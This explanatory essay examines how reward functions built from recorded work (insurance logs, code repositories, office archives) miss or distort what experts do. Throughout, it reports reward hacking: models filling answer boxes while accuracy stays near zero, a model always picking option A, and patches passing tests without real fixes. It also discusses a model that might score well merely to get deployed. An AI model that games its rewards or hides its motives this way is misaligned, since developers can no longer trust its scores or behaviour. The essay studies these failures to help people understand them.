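# What reward functions learned from recorded professional work miss or distort

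## How recorded work becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting the model's internal numbers so that whatever it did in high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. The reward function is the rule that assigns the score. The grader applies that rule to a piece of work, and can be a program that runs tests, a second model that reads the answer, or a person.

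Developers first applied reinforcement learning to language models where answers are easy to check, above all in mathematics. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes its spread since then into health care, financial modelling and office software, and the accompanying shortage of tasks, most of which people have to build from scratch. One way to ease the shortage is to use work records, which are any stored traces of work people have already done, such as log entries, tickets, charts or code changes. Some records are very detailed. The recording tool in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) stores every mouse and keyboard action together with a screenshot. Whole company archives are now on sale as a source of tasks, and Meta has a programme for recording its employees' keystrokes and screens.

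A record shows only part of the work. The sociologists Star and Strauss (1999) observed in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* that people only ever see work through a selection of indicators, such as finished artifacts or a changed state of affairs. A reward built on a record inherits that selection, so it is nearly always a proxy, a measurable quantity rewarded in place of what the developer wants. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of this kind of training, gives the example of a developer who rewards a model for correct answers and also for putting its answer in a box. The problems are too hard for the model, so it learns to fill boxes, and the formatting score climbs to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero. Training raises whichever part of the score the model is able to improve. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score in a way the designers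 did not want.

### A claim for 4,000

In an invented example, a claims handler at an insurance office deals with a burst pipe. The log afterwards has three entries: file opened, surveyor's report requested, payment of 4,000 approved. The payment was approved 22 minutes after the file was opened.

The record omits a phone call and a warning from those minutes. The handler rang the surveyor, who had been in the kitchen that morning and thought the whole floor would have to come up. A colleague at the next desk overheard the address and warned that duplicate claims had been coming in from that street, so the handler asked the surveyor whether he had seen the same damage under another policy, and he had not. The surveyor's written report arrived a week later.

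In *The Articulation of Project Work*, Strauss (1988) used the term articulation work for putting tasks and sequences of tasks together so that the whole project flows. This work, more plainly called coordination work, includes asking, warning, handing over and rescheduling. Some people are assigned to do it, but others do it unassigned. Strauss's example was the secretary on a research project, whom everybody considers invaluable but hardly anybody credits. The warning about duplicates is also unassigned coordination work, since it is in nobody's job description.

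Repair work is noticing and fixing what went wrong or was missing so that the official task can go on. *From Articulation Work to Categorical Work* treats this as part of articulation work and gives the example of a speaker who finds that the host forgot to order a projector and hurriedly prints a handout. Repair and coordination overlap, but they tend to go unrecorded for different reasons. Coordination happens mostly in speech, while a good repair removes the evidence that anything needed repairing. Judgment differs from both in that it means deciding what the rules leave open, in this case that a surveyor's word over the telephone was good enough for 4,000, when it might not have been for 40,000.

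### Five routes from record to reward

A developer with thousands of logs like this one can turn them into a training signal in five main ways: copying the recorded actions, inferring a reward from those actions, scoring the model's work by how close it is to the recorded product, rebuilding the task with its own grader, and basing the reward on the recorded reaction or outcome.

The most direct method is to copy the record. Imitation learning trains a model to do what the recorded person did in the recorded situation. It needs no reward function, but the effect is much like scoring each step by whether it matches the log. The claims model would in effect be rewarded for opening the file, requesting a report, and approving the payment without waiting for the report. It would learn not to wait, but not the handler's reasons for not waiting. Copying has another weakness, which even a perfect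 log would not fix. *Echoverse*, by Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, points out that a demonstration without errors doesn't teach a model how to recover from trouble or when to stop. Researchers often choose such demonstrations. *cotomi Act* (2026) presents an agent that learns office work by watching users, but its controlled test of the learned procedures used successful runs by software agents in place of human traces, which would also contain failures, interruptions and detours.

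Inverse reinforcement learning, as *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines it, starts from observed behaviour and looks for the reward function that best explains it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and finds behaviour that earns it. In an example from the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a learner studies an expert's routes through a city and tries to work out what the expert was weighing. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell, who thought a reward often describes behaviour more concisely than the actions themselves do. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, as later proofs make precise, so every method needs a further principle for choosing among them. Ng and Russell preferred the reward under which the expert's behaviour beats every alternative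 by a clear margin.

"Close files fast" and "request a report before every payment, whether or not anyone reads it" both fit the claims log well. "Pay what the damage costs" fits badly, because the log suggests that the handler didn't wait for the report, as someone with that motive would have. The survey's definition assumes that the learner observes each sequence of actions perfectly, but the log omits the telephone call, which makes the wrong motive look more likely.

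A developer can also ignore the steps and score how close the model's product comes to the recorded one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests a version of this, in which a grader model compares the new answer with a reference answer and gives a mark from 1 to 10, which is then rescaled to between 0 and 1. In the insurance office, the product is the decision, and the reward is highest at 4,000. But part of the basis for that figure came from a telephone call that left no trace in the file the model receives. To score well, the model has to guess a plausible amount and state it firmly. A model that stopped to ask for the surveyor's number would lose marks, because the reference answer contains no such request.

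Rebuilding the task takes more labour. The developer reconstructs the situation, has the model work in it and grades the result, either by checking the end state or by using a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for scoring the work. Pandya and colleagues build working copies of applications and control the underlying database, so their grader can compare the data before and after the model works. It does not examine the model's steps, and it allows changes beyond the required ones. In a copied claims system, the grader might check for a new report request and an approval of 4,000. The copy would not include the surveyor unless someone had added him.

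The rubric is for rebuilt tasks where a database cannot settle whether the work is good. Gunjal and colleagues had a model write 7 to 20 criteria for each task. In one version of their method the grader marks each criterion as met (c = 1) or not (c = 0), and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Their weights were 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. Suppose an insurance expert writes four criteria: request a report (1.0), stay within the policy limit (1.0), decide within half an hour (0.7) and send a civil letter (0.3). A model can meet all four and score 1 while paying a duplicate claim. If the expert remembers duplicates and adds paying them as a pitfall, weighted 0.9, the same behaviour scores 3.0/3.9, or about 0.77.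 The reward now includes the colleague's warning, but ignoring it lowers the score by less than a quarter.

The great advantage of rebuilding a task is that the person writing the rubric may know things that the log lacks. Kourabi and Patel describe contractors from finance, medicine and law who design the tasks, write the expected solutions and specify the rewards. *Rubrics as Rewards* also reports encouraging results. On held-out medical conversations, a model trained to imitate expert answers scored 20.4%, one rewarded for closeness to a reference answer scored 31.7%, and one rewarded through rubrics that a model had drawn from reference answers scored 35.9%. When the model wrote the rubrics without seeing reference answers, the score was only 32.0%. Both rubric scores come from a version in which the grader reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark. The comparison somewhat favors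 rubrics, because the benchmark itself marks answers against rubrics written by physicians. A rubric drawn from a reference answer is also unlikely to include anything the answer left out.

The fifth signal, and the easiest to collect, is what happened after the work was done, such as a maintainer accepting the code change, a customer closing the ticket, or a payment passing an audit. The developer can reward the outcome itself, or train a second model to predict the outcome and use its prediction as the score. In the claims office, a natural choice would be to reward approvals where the file stayed closed for 90 days. If the insurer underpays an honest claimant, the claimant will complain and the file will reopen. But a claimant who is paid twice for one kitchen floor won't complain, so the file stays closed and the duplicate payment counts as a complete success.

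### Four kinds of loss

The simplest loss is an event that nobody recorded, such as a telephone call. Recovering it requires asking the person who handled the work or recording more.

Sometimes an event is recorded as something else. Suppose the claims software blocks approval until the handler ticks "report received", and the handler ticks it based on what the surveyor has told them. This is a workaround, a departure from the official procedure that gets the work done despite an obstacle, and the log now contains a report that did not yet exist. Ordinary categories can have the same effect even without an obstacle. *From Articulation Work to Categorical Work* imagines two clerks entering data into one large database. One thinks of abortion as a crime and the other as a routine medical procedure, so only the second enters it as medical data. This may be worse for a learner than a gap in the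 record, because nothing looks missing.

Recorded work can also lack the reasons for the actions it contains. *TeleTune* (2026), a method for building agents' skills out of recorded usage, works from action sequences that carry no goals. Its designers even deleted the goal lines from an example they had borrowed for their prompt, so that it would match the data. Part of the reason for a step is what would have happened without it, which even the most complete log doesn't record. *Learning What to Skip* (2026) proves this for workflows made up of several AI components. It describes two worlds with identical logs in which every step was carried out, but where leaving out a certain step is harmless in one world and lowers the reward on some tasks in the other. Telling them apart requires either trying the omission or assuming something about its effect. Similarly, if every handler in ten thousand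 logs requested a written report, the logs can't show whether the request was a formality or kept the surveyor careful on the telephone.

Filters and lawyers remove some adequately recorded work before it reaches the developer, and what remains is mostly work whose success was easy to check. Kourabi and Patel describe one public pipeline that starts from 450,000 proposed code changes. Among other conditions, a change must have been accepted by the project, have an adequate description, touch more than one file, and include tests that fail before the change and pass after it. That leaves 21,336 tasks, under 5% of the original number. An insurer might likewise release only its undisputed files.

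### Reward and instilled goal

Even if a developer solved all these problems and had a reward that was correct on every recorded claim, the trained model might still pursue something else. A reward function is a rule outside the model, while the instilled goal is what the model pursues after training. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Rewarding a model for picking up trash builds up routines for recognising and seeking trash, but the model need not come to value the reward or what the designer had in mind.

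In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on 1,266 of them, deliberately keeping the right answer in position A. Every reward was correct, but a model could also earn it by always choosing A. When the researchers shuffled the positions, Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% correct to 31%, close to guessing, and chose A 94% of the time. Some models could still do the mathematics. A small Qwen model often worked out the right number and then picked a wrong option, usually A. The rate of this mismatch was 66% according to a grader model and 19% according to a simpler numerical check. Larger Qwen models mostly kept their accuracy under the same training, so a reward like this does not determine the outcome by itself. Real archives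 are unlikely to have a confound this crude, but their confounds are also harder to spot.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* turns this into a general argument. Training selects behaviour, so any motive that produces the rewarded behaviour can survive it. Its example is a coding agent rewarded for passing tests and for high ratings from a grader model. Such an agent might want reward itself, it might have a quite different long-term goal and score well in order to be deployed, or it might have a patchwork of narrower drives. Where the reward is flawed, the motive the developers intended can score worse than any of these. The essay allows that the intended motive may still survive, because training rarely pushes a model to the best possible score and what the model learned beforehand still has considerable influence. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral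 selection model*, explains that the motive matters because identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes after deployment.

The claims model might have learned either to pay what the damage cost or to approve any claim with a report request on file. Both rules score the same on an archive of honest claims. They differ when a duplicate claim comes with a report request, because only the second rule would approve it.

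### Whether enough records would do

People learn rewards from recorded work in the hope that, with enough records, a model can infer what experts know but can't put into words. Two studies offer some support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) found suggestive evidence that a customer support model passed on the practices of more able workers. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts screenshots and input events into tasks, then infers a hierarchy of objectives and a procedure for each task. When up to 15 recorded sessions were cut up and shuffled together, the system regrouped the pieces almost perfectly (0.974 on an index where 1 is full agreement). Its reconstructions matched 74.9% of the observed steps, against 30.3% for the best earlier method.

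Recorded verdicts seem to contain information that nobody has managed to write into a rubric. The best evidence comes from *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, in which Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) gathered 317 million judgments on 2.8 million texts, including accepted code changes, accepted papers and reader votes. They compared three ways of predicting the verdict: programs that check the text, those programs combined with written criteria, and a model trained directly on the texts and verdicts. The trained model predicted best in every field. In coding, checks and criteria together missed 8% to 28% of what the trained model could predict, depending on the task; in peer review and creative writing, they missed 34% to 39%. More criteria, better wording and stronger graders did not close the gap. When the trained model and the written criteria disagreed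 about which paper was likelier to gather citations, the research community had favoured the trained model's pick 4.4 times as often. Spangher and colleagues also found that the more weight a predictor put on written criteria, the more of the unwritten information it lost, which counts against using rubrics to pass on what experts cannot put into words.

It is unclear how far this carries over to the claims office. Spangher and colleagues claim only that the rival explanations they could test fail, not that they have shown the gap to be tacit knowledge. Their judges were also mostly reacting to a text that the model could read, whereas the surveyor's call is not in any text. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. A trace holds the path somebody took, without the alternatives or the moment of decision, so their procedures have sequences and loops but no branches. The handler would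 have waited for the written report if the surveyor had hesitated, but the procedure inferred from the log does not include that option.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) addresses the objection that training would need millions of recorded examples of every job, and doubts that this would stop rapid automation. But more data helps only if the missing part of the work affects what gets recorded. If handlers who have heard the warning refuse certain claims more often, a large archive will show that pattern, and a model may learn to spot duplicates even if no record mentions the warning. If the warning only leads handlers to ask one more question on the telephone, and the answer is nearly always reassuring, the logs look the same with or without the warning, so adding more of them would not help.

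## Software fixes taken from code repositories

AI developers have made the most progress using recorded work in software, because a code repository often stores both the finished work and a way to check it. A repository holds a project's files and their past versions. Anyone who finds a bug or wants a feature can open an issue, a written report that others can comment on. Anyone with a solution can propose it as a pull request, which consists of line-by-line edits (a patch) and a description. The project's maintainers, who decide what goes in, discuss the proposal, often ask for changes, and merge it once they accept it. Careful contributors include tests, small programs that run the code and check its output, so that nobody accidentally reintroduces the bug.

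### From bug report to training task

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) developed the method that later collections follow, though they used it to measure models rather than train them. They start with a merged pull request that resolves an issue and changes at least one test file. A script separates the new tests from the rest of the patch, restores the code to its state before the change, and runs the tests with and without the fix. The task is usable only if at least one test fails without the fix and passes with it.

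The model then gets the issue text and the old code, but not the tests. Its patch has to make all the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that passed before. The median task has 51 tests that check existing behaviour. Used as a reward function, this gives 1 if all the listed tests pass and 0 if any fails.

SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks were selected from 93,139 pull requests from 12 Python projects. Much later work relies on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks. According to *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), software engineers also read the tasks for this subset and removed those with vague issues or overly strict tests.

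The dataset omits much of the conversation about each fix. The task text includes comments on the issue only up to the pull request's first commit (the first saved version of the fix), because later ones could give away the solution. Jimenez and colleagues put some other early comments into a separate hints field, which their experiments did not use. The dataset also omits the maintainers' review of the fix, although the final patch reflects whatever they asked for.

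Training needs far more tasks than measurement does. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) automated the method for 20 programming languages, starting from 29.5 million pull requests. Only 8.6 million of those included tests, and only about 806,000 had both tests and a linked issue. Most of the remaining losses came when an automated agent tried to install each project and run its tests. The final collection has 32,079 tasks, or about one pull request in 920. Each task has to fit in a single self-contained environment, which excludes systems that need several services or an external database. The included work therefore probably needed less coordination than most.

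Badertdinov and colleagues also released over 120,000 tasks based on pull requests with no linked issue. A model wrote each problem statement from the pull request's description and patch. Of the 509 statements they checked, 23% gave away some detail of the solution.

Companies that train coding models do much the same. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes turning bug-fix pull requests into tasks with a test-based reward. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists a pool of tasks from its developers, vendors, and public collections including SWE-rebench V2. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes regenerating the task descriptions from the stored artifacts of each change. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) reports that its developers also inserted bugs into working code and generated matching issue descriptions, which gave them about 800,000 tasks.

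Rewritten descriptions make the reward more reliable, because the tests and the instructions are more likely to agree. But they also remove the part of the job where a developer works out what the person reporting a bug needs. People who report bugs are often wrong about the cause or leave out what matters, and someone who rewrites the description with the fix in view has already resolved these problems for the model.

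### Rewarding resemblance to the recorded fix

Test-based rewards require a working installation of every project. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, avoided this by comparing text. They gave a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 an issue and the relevant files, and used this reward function:

- −1 if the answer is not in the required format;
- otherwise, the similarity between the model's patch and the merged patch, from 0 to 1.

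SequenceMatcher, a standard Python tool, computes the similarity. It finds the longest run of characters that two strings share, then looks for further shared runs on either side. The score is 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total number of characters in both strings.

Suppose the recorded fix is the line `if count > limit:`, which has 17 characters. One model writes the equivalent condition `if limit < count:`. The tool matches "if", then "count" with the space before it, then the colon, so M = 9 matched characters, T = 34 total characters, and the score is 18/34, or about 0.53. Another model writes `if count >= limit:`, which is a bug because the condition now also holds when the two numbers are equal. This line contains all 17 recorded characters in the right order plus one more, so it scores 34/35, or about 0.97.

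A real patch is longer than one line, so a slip like this would change the total score much less. That may not help, because Wei and colleagues sampled 16 attempts at each issue and normalised the rewards within the group, which means each attempt is scored relative to the others. If the attempts at an issue differ only in this line, training reinforces the buggy version and discourages the correct one, however small the gap in raw score.

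Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may keep a model from exploring equivalent solutions. Still, training with it raised the share of SWE-bench Verified issues the model fixed from 5.4% to 34.8%, as judged by tests, when the model was given the right files. A version fine-tuned on written-out solutions built from the same pull requests fixed 29.6%. Some of the gain over the original model came from formatting, since only 12.2% of the original's answers had the required format, against 95.6% after training. Formatting doesn't explain the advantage over the fine-tuned version, which did slightly better on format than the reward-trained model.

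They also tried a stricter reward that gave 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. Its average was still about zero when training ended, because real patches vary too much for a model to reproduce one exactly. Partial resemblance must therefore be a useful signal. A patch that looks a lot like the merged one has usually at least changed the right place, which is most of what a weak model needs to learn. The problem in the example should matter more for a strong model, which already finds the right place and differs from the merged patch mainly in how it writes the fix.

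*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared this kind of reward with one in which a language model scores how similar two patches are in meaning. Training with the meaning-based reward gave better results. Textual similarity scores below about 0.5 were unreliable, and the correct but reversed condition scores barely more than that. However, the meaning-based reward still compares each patch with the merged one, so a better fix would earn nothing extra.

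Wei and colleagues also had a problem unrelated to the formula. In early experiments, each example included only the files that the original developer had changed, and the model learned to edit every file it saw. Jimenez and colleagues had found the same habit in a model they trained to imitate merged patches. Nobody had meant to reward this habit, but every file shown in those records needed an edit. Wei and colleagues addressed the problem by adding relevant files that the developer had not changed.

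### Ten bugs at Microsoft

Scoring a fix by tests or similarity assumes that the issue and the merged patch give a fair account of the job. In *The Secret Life of Bugs*, Aranda and Venolia (2009) examined how accurate and complete such accounts are. They reconstructed the history of each of ten recently closed bugs from Microsoft's product divisions in four passes. Nine of the bugs were chosen at random and one came through customer support.

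The first pass used only what software could extract from each bug's own record. The second added what software could extract from email and other electronic sources. In the third, a person read all this evidence and drew the connections the software had missed. The fourth added interviews with the people involved, 26 in all. The table shows how many events could be established after each pass, and the last column gives the totals for all ten bugs.

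| Evidence used | A security bug | The customer-support bug | All ten bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug record, read by software | 11 | 17 | 103 |
| Plus email and other traces, read by software | 11 | 78 | 315 |
| Plus a person's reading of the evidence | 138 | 149 | 519 |
| Plus interviews | 138 | 220 | 617 |

The bug records contained about one in six of the events in the bugs' histories. Three large bugs account for most of the total, and the histories of smaller bugs grew less when the missing events were added, in one case from 11 events to 16. But the records of small bugs were unreliable too. Aranda and Venolia found errors or misleading statements in seven of the ten records and important gaps in all ten. Even after they added every electronic trace they could find, nine of the ten histories lacked important details.

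More records did not always make the account of a bug more accurate. For one bug, software counted six people as involved, a person reading the records counted 15, and interviews reduced the number to nine. People who appeared often in the records had not necessarily contributed much.

The records mostly left out people's reasons. One tester filed a bug although she suspected a false alarm. In another case, a developer committed hundreds of lines of new code shortly after somebody found the bug. He had copied them from the code of his old company, which Microsoft had bought, and joined them to the existing program, but the log makes it look as if he wrote them very quickly. In two cases, somebody made the correct diagnosis early, but the others ignored it in a rush of email. A model trained on the final patches would learn the correct diagnosis but get no practice at noticing that a colleague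 had already made it.

Aranda and Venolia then surveyed Microsoft staff about the last bug each had helped to close, and 110 of 1,500 answered. The record of what people did to fix the bug was missing, incomplete or inaccurate in 35% of cases, and the record of the root cause was in 26%. The person named as the bug's owner was leading the work in only 34% of cases. Where the fix involved new code, 23% of the records had no link to that code. SWE-bench's collection method depends on this kind of link, so it would miss those fixes.

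The team closed three of the ten bugs without a fix. It decided that one was intended behaviour, chose not to fix another, and could not reproduce the third. These are ordinary decisions for a software team, but none of them could become a SWE-bench task, because each task is built from a merged change. A model trained on such tasks gets no practice at deciding that a report needs no fix. It also receives zero reward whenever it leaves the code alone, since at least one test always fails on the old code.

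All this evidence is old and comes from one company. Aranda and Venolia suggest that open-source projects may lose less information, because people there communicate mostly in writing and in public. If so, the gaps in SWE-bench-style tasks come more from what the recipe discards than from what nobody recorded. Those gaps would be easier to fix, since a developer can restore discarded comments but not unrecorded conversations.

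### Tests written for one change

The tests also come from the recorded work, and developers wrote them to check their own software, not to grade models. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description in 59.4% of the 138.

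The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that enforces some detail of the original fix. One issue is a request for a diagram tool to take account of type hints in Python code. The contributor's fix added a function named `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. The issue doesn't mention this function, so a model can solve the problem properly and still fail. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to exclude tests that call newly created functions, and the engineers who built SWE-bench Verified later looked for overly strict tests, but this task passed both checks.

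In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests check for behavior that the description doesn't mention. For example, one pull request fixed three separate problems with a mathematical function, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fixed that problem and failed the tests for the other two.

The share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark is disputed. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified tasks are flawed. OpenAI's count implies at least 16%, even if every task outside its audit is sound. The audit concentrated on tasks that a strong model failed, where flaws are most likely, so its 59.4% flaw rate is a poor estimate for the whole benchmark. Hard tasks matter most for training, though, because a model learns nothing more from tasks it always solves.

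OpenAI at first recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which also draws its tasks from repositories. Later in 2026 it audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated pipeline, with a researcher making the final judgment, flagged 27.4% of tasks, and a panel of software engineers flagged 34.1%. OpenAI attributes the flaws to the tasks' origin in repositories. Contributors and maintainers often exchange many messages over a change, and the tests they end up with are meant to check that particular change, not every other way of solving the problem.

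If a human contributor chose a function name different from the one the tests use, a maintainer would point it out and the contributor would rename it in a minute. The model gets only a reward of zero, with no explanation. If all its attempts at the task fail, a method that compares attempts within a group gets no training signal from them, and the flaw does little harm beyond wasting computation. The flaw does more harm when one attempt happens to use the right name and passes, because training then strengthens whatever produced that attempt.

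In OpenAI's first audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the project had added one. The model was being tested, not trained, but a training task with the same flaw would reward the same behaviour. A model could learn to reproduce the project's later changes instead of solving the problem it was given, and nothing in the recorded tasks would distinguish the two.

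Badertdinov and colleagues also found hidden naming requirements in their training tasks, dependence on outside web pages, and tests that fail because of unrelated code. They had a model label the affected tasks. The labels seem to identify real problems, since Claude Opus 4.5, given three attempts, solved 28% of a sample of clean tasks and 8% of a comparable sample of flagged ones. Developers can drop the flagged tasks or add the required names to the description. Badertdinov and colleagues did not train a model to test how much either remedy helps.

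### What maintainers would merge

A test can also be too easy to pass. The engineers on OpenAI's panel considered weak tests, which could give an incomplete fix full marks, the main problem in 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often the tests in SWE-bench Verified accept inadequate fixes. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects: scikit-learn (a machine learning library), Sphinx (which generates documentation) and pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models for 95 tasks and decided whether they would merge each one.

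The maintainers' decisions are somewhat noisy, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes without saying which they were. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, although all of them had originally been merged. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, if the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 50%.

After this correction, merge rates were still about 24 percentage points below test scores (standard error 2.7 points), compared with about 35 points without it. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after allowing for noise. METR also estimated how long a task could be, in the time a person would need for it, before a model's success rate fell to half. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions.

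The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Many concerned code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Some changes fixed the issue but broke something else. Others passed the tests without really fixing the issue. This last group is the most serious for a reward function, because the tests were meant to check whether the issue was fixed, whereas they were never designed to detect poor style.

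METR cautions that the study does not show that the models were unable to write acceptable code, because the agents had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise. Better instructions might also have removed many of the faults. The maintainers worked under unusual conditions, on old issues and without their normal automated checks. METR also told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models.

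The study also doesn't show that training on tests made the code worse. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues read a handful of patches by Claude 2 and by their own imitation-trained model, and noticed something similar. The patches solved the stated problem with primitive code, written with little regard for the rest of the project, while many of the human fixes also made improvements that would prevent later problems. Their own model had never received a reward from tests, so such rewards can't be the only cause. But a reward based on tests doesn't correct the habit, because a tidy fix and a clumsy one both score 1. Models can also pass tests by cheating, which is a different problem from writing an honest fix that no maintainer would accept.

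### Whether rubrics close the gap

One remedy is to add a rubric for what tests miss. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had an AI agent explore the repository as it stood before the fix and write weighted criteria for each task. The criteria cover whether the edits are no wider than necessary, whether they make the change requested in the issue, whether the patch avoids tricks such as weakening tests, and whether the code is likely to run properly. Another model then marks each criterion by reading the patch, without running any code.

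One Qwen coding model solved 54.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified when the rubrics were used to choose the best of its 16 attempts at each task. A random choice solved 39.6%, the best competing method solved 50.2%, and a perfect choice would have solved 65.6%. For the same model, exploring the repository gave a modest gain of 1.4 points over writing the rubrics from the problem statement alone.

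Some patches passed the tests but scored badly on the rubric, and METR's maintainers also rejected patches that had passed tests. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the criteria that such patches failed in a sample of 100 tasks. It judged 54% of the criteria useful, mostly because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual input. It judged the other 46% redundant, in conflict with the task, or tied to one particular way of doing things. Used as a reward, such a rubric would therefore add some of the maintainers' concerns, along with nearly as many requirements that no maintainer would impose. Raghavendra and colleagues leave training on the rubric to future work and mention reward hacking as one difficulty.

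In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the unnecessary demands by instructing the agent to write only criteria that any correct solution could meet. They scored 7,291 patches from 15 systems. When a passing and a failing patch from the same task were compared, the passing one scored higher about 83% of the time, counting ties as half. Still, 17.9% of the failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing one. The merged human fixes averaged 0.81 out of 1, and 9.4% scored below 0.5. When the agent wrote a new rubric for the same task, a patch's score changed by 0.11 on average.

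The rubrics also favoured solutions that resembled the recorded one. Passing patches written like the merged patch scored higher than passing patches written differently, although the agent was given only the merged patch's line count. The rubrics also separated them from failing patches more reliably (87% of pairs against 76%). Gerek and colleagues ran this comparison because the model that wrote the rubrics was trained after all the tasks were public and might have memorised the original fixes. Whatever the cause, a reward based on these rubrics would still be biased toward the recorded answer, though less than SWE-RL's.

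Both groups judged their rubrics mainly by agreement with the tests. That is a reasonable first check, but a rubric that agreed perfectly with the tests would miss everything they miss. Comparing rubric scores with maintainers' decisions, such as those METR collected, would be a much better check of whether rubrics capture what the tests leave out.

Review comments might be a better source of criteria than the code alone, since maintainers use them to say what they object to. Wei and colleagues collected discussions, review comments and intermediate versions for 24 million merged pull requests, but their reward uses only the final patch. Comments would probably help most with a project's conventions, which reviewers have to explain to newcomers, and less with judgments that reviewers make without explanation. Spangher and colleagues' results for coding suggest that these unexplained judgments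 are a substantial part of review.

Training a grader on the verdicts would capture some of that, but verdicts are noisy. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had merged. They rated around 85% of those human fixes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so much of the disagreement was about finishing touches. A grader trained on single verdicts would learn one reviewer's taste in finishing touches along with the faults that nearly every reviewer would catch.

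It is unclear whether newer models narrow the gap by themselves. In METR's sample, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, which is encouraging. But across the whole sample, test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates. METR considers this weak evidence, and the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the comparison includes only models that were the best of their time. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the study can't show whether the gap is narrower for the models of late 2026.

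Better models may also make the remaining faults harder for a grader to find. Gerek and colleagues compared the average rubric scores of each system's passing and failing patches. The difference was 0.48 for the weakest of the 15 systems and 0.06 for the strongest. The strongest system's failing patches met nearly as many criteria as its passing ones, so a reward based on those criteria would barely separate the two.

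## Office documents and company archives turned into graded tasks

A code repository often holds a bug report, a fix and a test for the same change. An office mostly keeps the finished document, such as a contract, a forecast or a set of slides. The manager may have made the request aloud, and no program can run a forecast to see whether it works. To turn an office document into a training task, a developer has to recover or invent the request, collect the materials the worker used, and find a way to grade the result.

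### What developers are buying

Contractors can supply the request along with the document, because they did the work themselves. WIRED reported in January 2026 that OpenAI and Handshake AI, a training-data company, were asking contractors for real files from their past and current jobs. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, contractors had to pair each finished file with the original request, such as a manager's instruction, and OpenAI preferred work that had taken hours or days. In the internal document WIRED quoted, the stated purpose was measuring models, but WIRED also described the files as training material.

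Before uploading files, contractors had to remove or disguise personal information, confidential data and unpublished plans. OpenAI offered them a ChatGPT-based tool for this. Legal experts warned that this relies heavily on each contractor's judgment of what is confidential. Removing information can also change the task. For example, a sales forecast might be low because the company planned to withdraw the product. If the contractor deletes the plan, the forecast looks like a mistake even though it was sensible.

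Company archives contain requests, drafts and conversations as well as finished documents. Developers use them to build simulated workplaces, called reinforcement learning gyms, in which agents practise office tasks. Forbes reported in April 2026 that closed startups were selling their archives for this purpose. According to Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives*, which retells the Forbes report, SimpleClosure, a firm that winds down startups, had handled nearly 100 such deals in a year, at $10,000 to $100,000 per company. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) puts the count at over 150 by October. It also reports that one founder got roughly $25,000 for his code and expected about $15,000 more for his company's data in Google, Notion, Figma and Slack.

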